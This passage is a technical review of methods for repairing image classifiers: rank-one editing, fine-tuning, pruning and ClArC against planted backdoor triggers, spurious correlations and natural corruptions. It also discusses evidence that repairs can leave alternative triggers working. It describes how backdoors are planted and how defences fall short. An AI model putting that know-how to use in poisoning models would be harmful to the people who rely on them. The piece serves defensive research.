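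Yang and colleagues also point out a simpler advantage of the repair setting, which is that the right value already exists. The network produces $v^*$ whenever it processes the clean image, and its later layers already turn that value into an answer, though this helps only if the answer is correct.

### Results on backdoors

For the main tests, Yang and colleagues blended a Firefox logo into training images at 50% visibility and changed their labels to the first class in the dataset. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 (500 images) and 0.1% of ImageNet (about 1,300), and trained a ResNet-18 on each.

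They compared their method with fine-tuning of the last convolutional layer, with a pruning method, and with two versions of class artifact compensation (ClArC). Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, introduced ClArC for spurious correlations, which they name after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. They find the direction $u$ in a layer's features that separates images with the pattern from images without it. The projective version, P-ClArC, then replaces each input $h$ to the next layer with

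$$h' = (I - uu^\top)\,h + uu^\top z$$

where $u$ has a length of 1, $I$ is the matrix that leaves $h$ unchanged, and $z$ is the average for images without the pattern. Every image now has the same amount of the pattern's feature. The augmentative version, A-ClArC, uses the average for images with the pattern instead, and then trains the later layers to cope with it.

| Repair of the ResNet-18 | Cleansed samples | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ASR | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ASR |
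|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.67% | 99.94% | 69.05% | 87.24% |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 90.83% | 73.07% | 65.95% | 79.91% |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 91.58% | 13.22% | 68.42% | 21.86% |
| Pruning | 20 | 89.70% | 12.19% | 65.59% | 13.81% |
| P-ClArC | 20 | 89.97% | 6.21% | 65.42% | 8.09% |
| A-ClArC | 20 | 92.53% | 6.32% | 67.17% | 8.73% |
| Editing, final layer | 1 | 92.93% | 2.57% | 67.87% | 3.01% |
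| Editing, chosen layers | 1 | 93.65% | 1.34% | 66.77% | 1.61% |
| Editing, chosen layers | 20 | 93.61% | 0.26% | 68.84% | 0.12% |

One cleansed sample was enough to make the trigger nearly useless on both datasets. The edit barely lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 2.3 points, most of the 3-point drop allowed. With 20 samples, ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

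Editing only the final layer achieves most of the improvement over fine-tuning, even without choosing which layers to edit. With one sample, it reduced the success rate to about 3% or less. On ImageNet, choosing the layers lowered the success rate by a further 1.4 points and accuracy by another 1.1 points. The choice made more difference with a second trigger, a Phoenix logo. With one sample on ImageNet, the success rate fell from 78.24% to 15.24% when the researchers edited the final layer and to 6.15% when the method chose the layers.

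To test the method's choice of layer, they edited each layer separately, ranked the results, and checked whether the method had picked the best one. It had done so for four of five ResNet-18 networks, four of five ResNet-34s and one of two EfficientNet-B4s, or nine of twelve networks overall. Random guessing would be right one time in eight for a ResNet-18 and less often for the others, so the score evidently contains useful information, but twelve networks are too few to establish how reliable it is.

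The comparison leaves out stronger methods. Neural attention distillation, BAN and path-aware minimisation all improve on plain fine-tuning, though their published tests used thousands of clean images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a later version of ClArC that penalises the network's sensitivity to the pattern and generally does better than the two versions in the table.

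On BlockMNIST, editing with a single cleansed sample reduced the researchers' measure of feature leakage from 3.597 to 2.417 and accuracy from 99.17% to 99.03%. Fine-tuning on 20 samples reduced leakage to 2.929. The measure comes from attribution maps, which cannot prove that the network relied on the uninformative block.

### Spurious correlations: closing the gap from above

For the tests on spurious correlations, Yang and colleagues blended the Firefox logo into half the training images of one CIFAR-10 class and 60% of those of one ImageNet class, leaving the labels correct. They measured accuracy on test images of those classes with and without the logo. The skin photographs already had their coloured patches.

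| Data and repair | Cleansed samples | Accuracy without the pattern | Accuracy with the pattern | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | – | 94.42% | 100.00% | 5.58 |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuning | 20 | 88.97% | 99.62% | 10.65 |
| CIFAR-10, P-ClArC | 20 | 16.89% | 17.12% | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, A-ClArC | 20 | 76.77% | 79.34% | 2.57 |
| CIFAR-10, editing | 20 | 94.30% | 94.42% | 0.12 |
| ImageNet, none | – | 81.25% | 91.66% | 10.41 |
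| ImageNet, A-ClArC | 20 | 75.66% | 82.25% | 6.59 |
| ImageNet, editing | 20 | 81.25% | 83.33% | 2.08 |
| Skin photographs, none | – | 61.5% | 87.5% | 26.0 |
| Skin photographs, fine-tuning | 20 | 53.0% | 64.5% | 11.5 |
| Skin photographs, A-ClArC | 20 | 54.5% | 59.5% | 5.0 |
| Skin photographs, editing | 10 | 61.0% | 62.5% | 1.5 |

Editing produced the best combination of a small gap and high accuracy on all three datasets. A small gap is not enough by itself. On CIFAR-10, P-ClArC nearly closed the gap by making the network fail on most images of the class, with or without the logo. According to Delzer and Bender, this can happen because the projection applies to every image and removes part of the object along with the pattern, unless the pattern's direction is orthogonal to the core features.

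In the skin photographs, editing reduced the accuracy gap between images with and without patches from 26 points to 1.5. Accuracy fell by 25 points on images with patches and barely changed on those without, going from 61.5% to 61.0%. The repair removed the advantage the patches gave the network but did not make it any better at judging lesions.

An edit replaces the network's response to the corrupted image with its own response to the cleansed one. In a backdoored CIFAR-10 network, the response to the cleansed image is correct about 94% of the time, so copying it usually restores the right answer. In the skin network, that response is correct only about 61% of the time, and the edit copies the errors along with the correct answers. If the network treats a missing patch as a sign of cancer, the edit extends that mistake to photographs that have a patch.

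Overall accuracy on the skin photographs nevertheless rose from 79% to 80%. Only benign lesions have patches in this archive, so the network may have become better at recognising malignant ones, but the published results do not give accuracy for each class. They also do not include a test on malignant lesions with patches pasted beside them, which would show whether the repair had made the network less likely to make the dangerous error of classifying a malignant lesion as benign.

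Some of the remaining gaps are too small to interpret. ImageNet's usual test set has 50 images per class, so a gap of 2.08 points is about one photograph. Every figure for the skin photographs is a multiple of half a point, which would fit groups of 200 images. If so, 1.5 points would be three photographs.

With the Phoenix logo, editing with 20 samples raised accuracy on the clean images from 94.67% to 97.15% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.08% to 81.25% on ImageNet. The network may have learned to rely more on the object. But overall accuracy fell slightly on both datasets, so the edited network may simply have become more likely to assign any image to that class.

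### Waterbirds and the Group DRO baseline

The Waterbirds result looks different because accuracy rose on the group where the network was least accurate. Yang and colleagues edited a ResNet-34 with ten cleansed samples, and its worst-group accuracy rose from 62.90% to 69.18% while overall accuracy stayed at 87.7%.

The difference probably lies in what the worst group contains. Weakening the network's response to patches cannot help with a skin photograph that has no patch. A water bird on land has a misleading background, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks trained on Waterbirds could recognise most of the birds once the background was removed. Weakening the response to the background lets the bird's features determine the answer.

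The comparison with Group DRO is harder to accept. Yang and colleagues report that Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of only 63.60%, less than a point above the unrepaired network, but other published figures for Group DRO are much higher.

| Source | Network | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | ResNet-34 | 62.90% | 63.60% |
| Sagawa and colleagues, standard settings | ResNet-50 | 60.0% | 76.9% |
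| Sagawa and colleagues, strong penalty on large weights | ResNet-50 | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Sagawa and colleagues, short training run | ResNet-50 | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Sagawa and colleagues, all settings tuned | ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 91.4% |

A separate study, *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), reports 83% for Group DRO and 60% for ordinary training. The smaller network is unlikely to explain a shortfall of about 20 points. A more likely cause is overfitting to the small groups, a weakness of Group DRO that Delzer and Bender also point out.

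The edited network's 69.18% is therefore better than this baseline but lower than the result Group DRO achieved in the original paper even with standard settings. Editing needs much less information, though, because it does not require a group label for every training image. The results support editing as a partial repair for Waterbirds, but not as a replacement for methods that use those labels.

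### One attack, and other kinds of network

These experiments covered only images, and all the planted patterns were logos blended into them. Yang and colleagues chose this attack because it strongly affects the network, and they expect the repair to carry over to stealthier attacks. It may not, because a conspicuous logo produces a distinctive key, which is the easy case for the update formula. A trigger that slightly warps the whole picture may change many ordinary features a little, and $C^{-1}$ would have less to separate.

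An edit can affect other inputs in which the same feature legitimately appears. When Santurkar and colleagues edited a classifier to treat snowy roads as ordinary roads, its accuracy on 246 test images containing snow fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three fewer correct classifications. They warn against such an edit if snow is essential to recognising some of the classes. Editing the response to a yellow square on a stop sign could cause the same problem if some genuine signs are yellow and square.

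Edits to language models also have side effects. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, trained models on controlled sets of facts and then edited some of those facts. Their results suggest that an edit has more side effects when the subject of the fact is linked to many other things or is firmly embedded in the model. If this also holds for image classifiers, a pattern that shares features with many classes would be riskier to edit than an isolated logo.

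In *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025), Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the rank-one repair, change even less of the network by replacing a single weight. They treat a spurious feature as a class of its own, train only the last layer of a copy of the network to recognise that class, and find the connection that matters most to it. They then replace that connection's weight in the original network. They also let the repairer choose how far to neutralise the feature, which they consider important because some spurious features are useful. A sea background, for example, is often a good reason to expect a seagull.

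Yang and colleagues tested only convolutional networks. Many current image models are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and combine information from them using a mechanism called attention. Editing methods for language models usually change the transformer's other main component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose weight matrices fit the description of keys and values. *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (2024) uses a search to narrow down the possible locations for an edit, then trains a separate procedure to choose among them. Huang, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *Model Editing for Vision Transformers*, found that attention influences these networks' predictions more than the MLPs do. Their method identifies the parts of the attention mechanism most responsible for an error and removes the corresponding features. A repair designed around one layer's weight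 matrix may therefore target the wrong component in a vision transformer.

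## Does a repair remove the dependence or only the pattern it was shown?

The corrupted samples define the fault to be repaired, so a repair can correct every sample and still leave the network dependent on a broader feature than the pattern they show. For example, photographs of a yellow square used to repair a road-sign network give the repair method no information about orange squares or faded stickers.

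A small change to the classifier with a trigger shows how this can happen. Suppose the square affects the score through an internal detector $h$:

$$f = 5c + v h, \qquad h = a p + b q$$

Here $c$ is the core feature, $p$ is 1 when a yellow square is present, and $q$ is 1 when an orange square is present. No training image had an orange square, but the detector responds to orange squares because they resemble yellow ones. Let $a = 1$, $b = 0.6$ and $v = 10$. A repair could set $a$ to zero, so that yellow squares no longer activate the detector, or set $v$ to zero, so that the detector no longer affects the score. The table gives the scores for an input of class −1, for which a negative score is correct.

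| Input of class −1 | Before repair | After setting $a = 0$ | After setting $v = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No square | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Yellow square | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| Orange square | 1 | 1 | −5 |

Clean images and yellow squares cannot distinguish the two repairs. Only the orange square does.

In this example, fine-tuning on yellow squares with their correct labels would mostly produce the narrow repair. The score changes by 10 per unit of $a$ but by only 1 per unit of $v$, so gradient descent at first lowers $a$ ten times as fast. When $a$ reaches zero, $v$ is still about 9.95, and the network still gives the orange square the attacker's label. If the network instead started with $a = 10$, $b = 6$ and $v = 1$, it would produce the same scores before the repair, but fine-tuning would mostly lower $v$ and remove the whole dependence. How far a repair generalises can therefore depend on internal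 details that are not visible in the network's answers.

### The same trigger at other strengths and positions

Yang and colleagues tested whether rank-one editing with a single corrupted sample also works on variants of the trigger. They trained one network on a logo at four levels of visibility and edited it with one sample, apparently at 50% visibility. They trained another on the logo in five positions and edited it with a sample with the logo at the bottom right.

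| Variant of the logo | ASR before repair | After pruning | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% visible | 95.29% | 26.86% | 5.17% |
| 30% visible | 95.15% | 30.84% | 6.84% |
| 70% visible | 97.81% | 32.42% | 7.65% |
| 100% visible | 99.21% | 37.19% | 7.91% |
| Bottom right | 99.74% | 29.31% | 6.36% |
| Top left | 99.57% | 34.42% | 9.24% |
| Centre | 99.76% | 34.58% | 9.47% |
| Bottom left | 99.90% | 34.88% | 8.95% |

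The edit generalized well to variants other than the one used to make it. The attack success rate stayed below 8% at every visibility tested and below 10% at every position tested, although for some variants it was about 50% higher than for the one used in the edit. Overall accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points in the visibility test and 0.4 percentage points in the position test.

However, both networks had trained on all of these variants. A network that has linked one logo in five places to one label may well use the same detector for all of them, especially since convolutional filters slide across the whole image. The test shows that an edit can work on variants that the attacker used and the repairer missed, which is useful because a search for poisoned samples often finds only some of them. But it does not show what happens with a pattern that was absent from both the training data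 and the repairer's samples, like the orange square.

The results also lack a comparison with a network that never had the backdoor. The paper calls its unrepaired networks "benign", but their attack success rate is above 95%, so they must be the backdoored ones. Their accuracy suggests the dataset is CIFAR-10. A clean network that misclassifies about 8% of CIFAR-10 images would give any particular wrong label to about 1% of them, so most of the remaining 5% to 9% success rate is probably left over from the backdoor. In the main CIFAR-10 test, where the logo had only one form, editing with one sample left a success rate of 1.34%.

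### Triggers that nobody planted

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns that differ from the original trigger but still produce the attacker's label, which they call alternative triggers. They used BAN and neural attention distillation (NAD), two guided forms of fine-tuning, to repair ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, then measured how often each kind of trigger worked.

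| Original trigger | Original, after BAN | Alternative, after BAN | Original, after NAD | Alternative, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| Slight warping of the image | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Blended image | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| A different pattern for each image | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

Most of the success rates for the original trigger are close to 10%, about what one would expect from a working classifier if the count includes images that really belong to the target class. By the usual measure, nearly all of these repairs succeeded. Fine-tuning on the original trigger with correct labels gave a similar result for three of the four backdoors. The original trigger's success rate was close to chance, but alternative triggers were often still highly effective. Min and colleagues had found this kind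 of repair the most durable of those they tested.

To explain this, Abad and colleagues propose that all the triggers use a shared direction in the network's features. They average the output of the last internal layer over clean images, giving $\mu_{\text{clean}}$, and over the same images with the trigger, giving $\mu_{\text{trig}}$. The direction is

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}} \rVert_2}$$

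In a network with the patch backdoor, they then shifted the features of 100 clean images along $d$. The average probability of the attacker's label rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the full shift, and to nearly 100% at the full shift. The last layer evidently responds strongly to this direction.

The network reduces the 3,072 numbers in an image to 512 features, so many different changes to the image can produce the same shift in the features. A repair might stop the original trigger from causing that shift without changing how the last layer responds to the shift. This is the narrow repair in the example above, where yellow squares no longer activate the detector but the detector still affects the score.

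The account is plausible, but the high success rates are weak evidence for it, because small perturbations also fool networks that have no backdoor. Nakkiran's ordinary perturbations almost always fooled such networks with an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255, and Abad and colleagues used limits between 8/255 and 32/255 in most of their tests. An 80% success rate on a repaired network could therefore come from ordinary adversarial weakness, even if the repair had removed the backdoor completely.

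Testing alternative triggers on a network that had never been poisoned would distinguish between these explanations. The researchers trained such networks but report testing them only with the original triggers, which worked at about the rate expected by chance.

Some of their other results also fit the simpler explanation. On the unrepaired networks, an ordinary targeted attack, which ignores the direction $d$, succeeded about as often as the search guided by $d$. With the patch backdoor and a limit of 32/255, the success rates were 99.89% for the ordinary attack and 99.78% for the guided search. The guided search followed $d$ more closely, but the last layer's weights for the target class have a large component along $d$, so any perturbation that raises the score for that class is likely to move the features partly in that direction.

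Attacks that aimed only to cause some mistake chose the backdoor's target class less often than most others. Abad and colleagues argue that this is because such attacks cross the nearest boundary between classes, and the backdoor region is not near most images. If the backdoor had made the target class easy to reach from ordinary images, one might expect these attacks to choose it more often.

They also fine-tuned networks on the alternative triggers with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, those triggers remained more than 95% effective after fine-tuning for three of the four backdoors in both kinds of network tested. Ordinary adversarial weakness is similarly hard to remove, so adversarial training has to keep searching for new perturbations.

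With the missing control, one could estimate how much of the backdoor's effect survived a repair. Let $A$ be the success rate of alternative triggers on each network:

$$\text{share remaining} = \frac{A_{\text{repaired}} - A_{\text{never poisoned}}}{A_{\text{before repair}} - A_{\text{never poisoned}}}$$

Suppose the rate is 95% before the repair and 80% after it. If a never-poisoned network has a rate of 10%, then 70/85, or 82%, of the backdoor's effect remains. If the never-poisoned network's rate is 78%, only 2/17, or 12%, remains. If it is also 95%, the test cannot measure the backdoor, and the experimenters need a smaller perturbation limit.

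Unlike a normal trigger, each alternative trigger is also specific to one image and one network. An attacker who could compute them for a repaired network could probably attack a clean one in the same way. Abad and colleagues say the strongest evidence for their account would be a single pattern that worked across many images and networks, and they leave the search for one to future work. Min and colleagues provide better evidence that repairs can leave part of a backdoor in place, because their test included a network that had never been poisoned.

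### Noise, blur and weather

Natural corruption such as fog raises the same question, even though the network has not learned a false link between the fog and a label. Someone repairing the network can add artificial fog to as many images as needed, but cannot know in advance every kind of corruption that will appear in the network's inputs.

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Temme and colleagues, 2018) found that networks trained on one kind of image distortion outperformed people on that kind but did very badly on others. For example, training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did not make networks robust to uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount.

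Later repair studies mostly use a standard set of 15 corruptions, including several kinds of noise and blur, snow, frost, fog, and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. They usually repair a network for one corruption and then test it on that corruption, the other 14, and clean images.

In *DeepRepair*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2020) start with 1,000 images that have one kind of corruption and that the network misclassifies. They use style transfer to copy the visual style of these images onto the ordinary training images, then train on the restyled images together with general changes such as rotation. The repaired networks correctly classified between 35% and 80% of the remaining failures of the same kind, depending on the network and the corruption. The unrepaired networks scored zero on these images because the researchers had selected only images that those networks got wrong.

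Repairing one of the three networks for one kind of corruption also raised its accuracy on failures of the other kinds by similar amounts. That seems to contradict the findings of Geirhos and colleagues, but the general image changes may explain much of the gain. On the largest network, AugMix, which applies such changes without copying the look of the corruption, did better than DeepRepair on at least eight of the 15 kinds. The repair may therefore have made the network more robust in general, with little of the improvement due to the particular corruption in the repair set. Accuracy on clean images rose for two of the three networks and did not fall for the third.

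*ArchRepair* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) also uses 1,000 failures on one kind of corruption plus the original training set. It finds the block of layers that seems most responsible for the failures and changes both the block's weights and its design. On CIFAR-10, this raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on 14 of the 15 kinds of corruption, and the average gain over all 15 was 8.5 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, the average gain was only 1.2 points, and accuracy fell on shot noise and snow. The researchers report that repairing for one kind of corruption did not harm accuracy on clean images or on other kinds.

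The CIFAR-10 gains may be partly an artefact of the data split. The repair samples are corrupted test photographs. The researchers remove those exact images from the test set but apparently keep the same photographs at other severities. Up to 4,000 of the remaining 49,000 test images (8%) would then show photographs that the network had just trained on. The clean images and those with other kinds of corruption also come from the same photographs.

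Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *AR2*, avoid this problem by corrupting the training photographs. Their method uses class activation maps, which show how strongly each part of an image supports a given class. For a clean image $x$ and its corrupted version $\tilde{x}$, they minimise

$$\sum_c \Bigl[\text{MSE}\bigl(M_c(x;\theta),\, M_c(x;\theta_0)\bigr) + \alpha\,\text{MSE}\bigl(M_c(\tilde{x};\theta),\, M_c(x;\theta_0)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

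where $M_c$ is the map for class $c$, $\theta_0$ is the original weights, $\theta$ is the weights under repair, and MSE is the mean squared difference. The second term makes the map for the corrupted image resemble the original network's map for the clean one. The first keeps the map for the clean image from changing much. This step alternates with ordinary fine-tuning on clean and corrupted images. Like rank-one editing, the method treats the original network's response to the clean image as the target.

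Zhang and colleagues repaired a separate network for each of 15 kinds of corruption, using only the middle of five severities, and tested each network on its own kind at all five. Their scaled error score, which can exceed 100, fell on average from 94.2 to 30.4 on CIFAR-10 and from 76.4 to 54.0 on ImageNet. AugMix scored 42.5 and 64.1, but it used one network for all 15 kinds. Choosing among the specialised networks requires knowing which kind of corruption to expect.

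They also tested each repaired network on the 14 kinds of corruption it had not been repaired for, which gives 210 combinations per dataset. On CIFAR-10, the error score rose in only seven, six of them after repairs for reduced contrast. On ImageNet, it rose in 72, by an average of 0.84. The repairs therefore seldom did much harm elsewhere, but that doesn't mean they fixed the network's failures on other corruptions. A network that improved by a fraction of a point on snow would still fail on most of the snowy images it had failed on before.

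*PatchNAS* (Fang, Li and colleagues) leaves the original network unchanged and adds a small extra network. A gate examines each input's internal features, and if it predicts a failure, the extra network corrects the output of the stage that seems to be at fault. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on four networks and 15 kinds of noise, and states that performance on normal samples will not fall. That is certain only for inputs the gate does not flag, since a clean image flagged by mistake could receive a new answer. The original network's dependence remains, so a corruption the gate misses would cause the same errors as before.

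| Method | Corrupted images used for repair | Other kinds of corruption | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 1,000 failures of one kind | Accuracy rose by similar amounts | No loss of accuracy; a gain for two of three networks |
| Qi and colleagues | 1,000 failures of one kind | No harm reported | No harm reported |
| Zhang and colleagues | Training images with one kind, at the middle severity | Worse in 3% of combinations on CIFAR-10 and 34% on ImageNet | Error fell from 8.6% to 6.1–7.5% on CIFAR-10; 23.9% before and 23.8–24.5% after on ImageNet |

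### Why clean accuracy can fall

All the methods in the table use clean images as well as corrupted ones. Yu and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on only the few collected failures would cause overfitting. Accuracy on clean images can fall even when there are plenty of corrupted images, because the best features for classifying blurred images are not the best ones for sharp images.

Suppose a classifier uses a weighted sum of two features, an object's coarse shape and its fine detail. In a clear image, their averages are 1 and 2 for one class and −1 and −2 for the other. Each feature has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Blur leaves the shape unchanged but reduces the detail to noise with an average of zero. The table compares three choices of weights.

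| Weights on shape and detail | Accuracy on clear images | Accuracy on blurred images |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), best for clear images | 98.7% | 67.3% |
| (1, 0), best for blurred images | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| (1, 0.5), close to the best for an equal mix | 96.3% | 81.4% |

Training only on blurred images would move the weights to (1, 0), because using detail doesn't help on those images. This lowers performance on clear images by 14.6 points. Adding clear images to the training set recovers most of that loss but lowers performance on blurred images by a few points.

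A deep network may avoid this trade-off by learning to detect blur and using different features for blurred inputs. If so, the repair may help only with the kind of blur the network has learned to detect.

Including clean images in fine-tuning does not always keep the error on clean images from rising. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on clean and corrupted CIFAR-100 images without aligning the maps, that error rose from 27.4% to 31.7%. With the alignment, it was between 26.0% and 27.6%.

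### What a convincing test needs

To test whether a repair removed a dependence, experimenters need to include patterns that were not in the repair set. For a backdoor, these should include variants the attacker used and similar patterns the network never trained on, such as the orange square. For natural corruption, experimenters can hold back whole families, for example by repairing with noise and testing on blur. The repair and test images also need to be made from different photographs. When a repair uses only one sample, experimenters should repeat it with different samples, because the result may depend on which image they chose.

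The clean inputs should include some that naturally resemble the pattern. A sign network that ignored everything yellow would pass every test with yellow and orange stickers, but it might also fail on genuine yellow signs. If such signs are rare, these failures could have little effect on overall accuracy, so the test should report accuracy for each affected class and count the inputs that the network classified correctly before the repair but incorrectly after it.

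For a backdoor or a spurious correlation, the right comparison is a network of the same design, trained without the corrupting pattern and tested on the same altered inputs as the repaired network. Hesse and colleagues trained such a network on skin photographs without patches, but they did not report how it classified malignant lesions with patches added. That result would have shown how many of the repaired network's errors came from its earlier training and how many came from the patch covering or distorting part of the picture.

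For noise or fog, the unrepaired network has usually never trained on the corruption, so comparing it with the repaired network cannot show whether the corrupted samples were necessary. A better comparison is with a copy of the unrepaired network that receives the same amount of further training and the same general image changes, but no corrupted samples. If the copy improves as much as the repaired network, the gain did not come from those samples.
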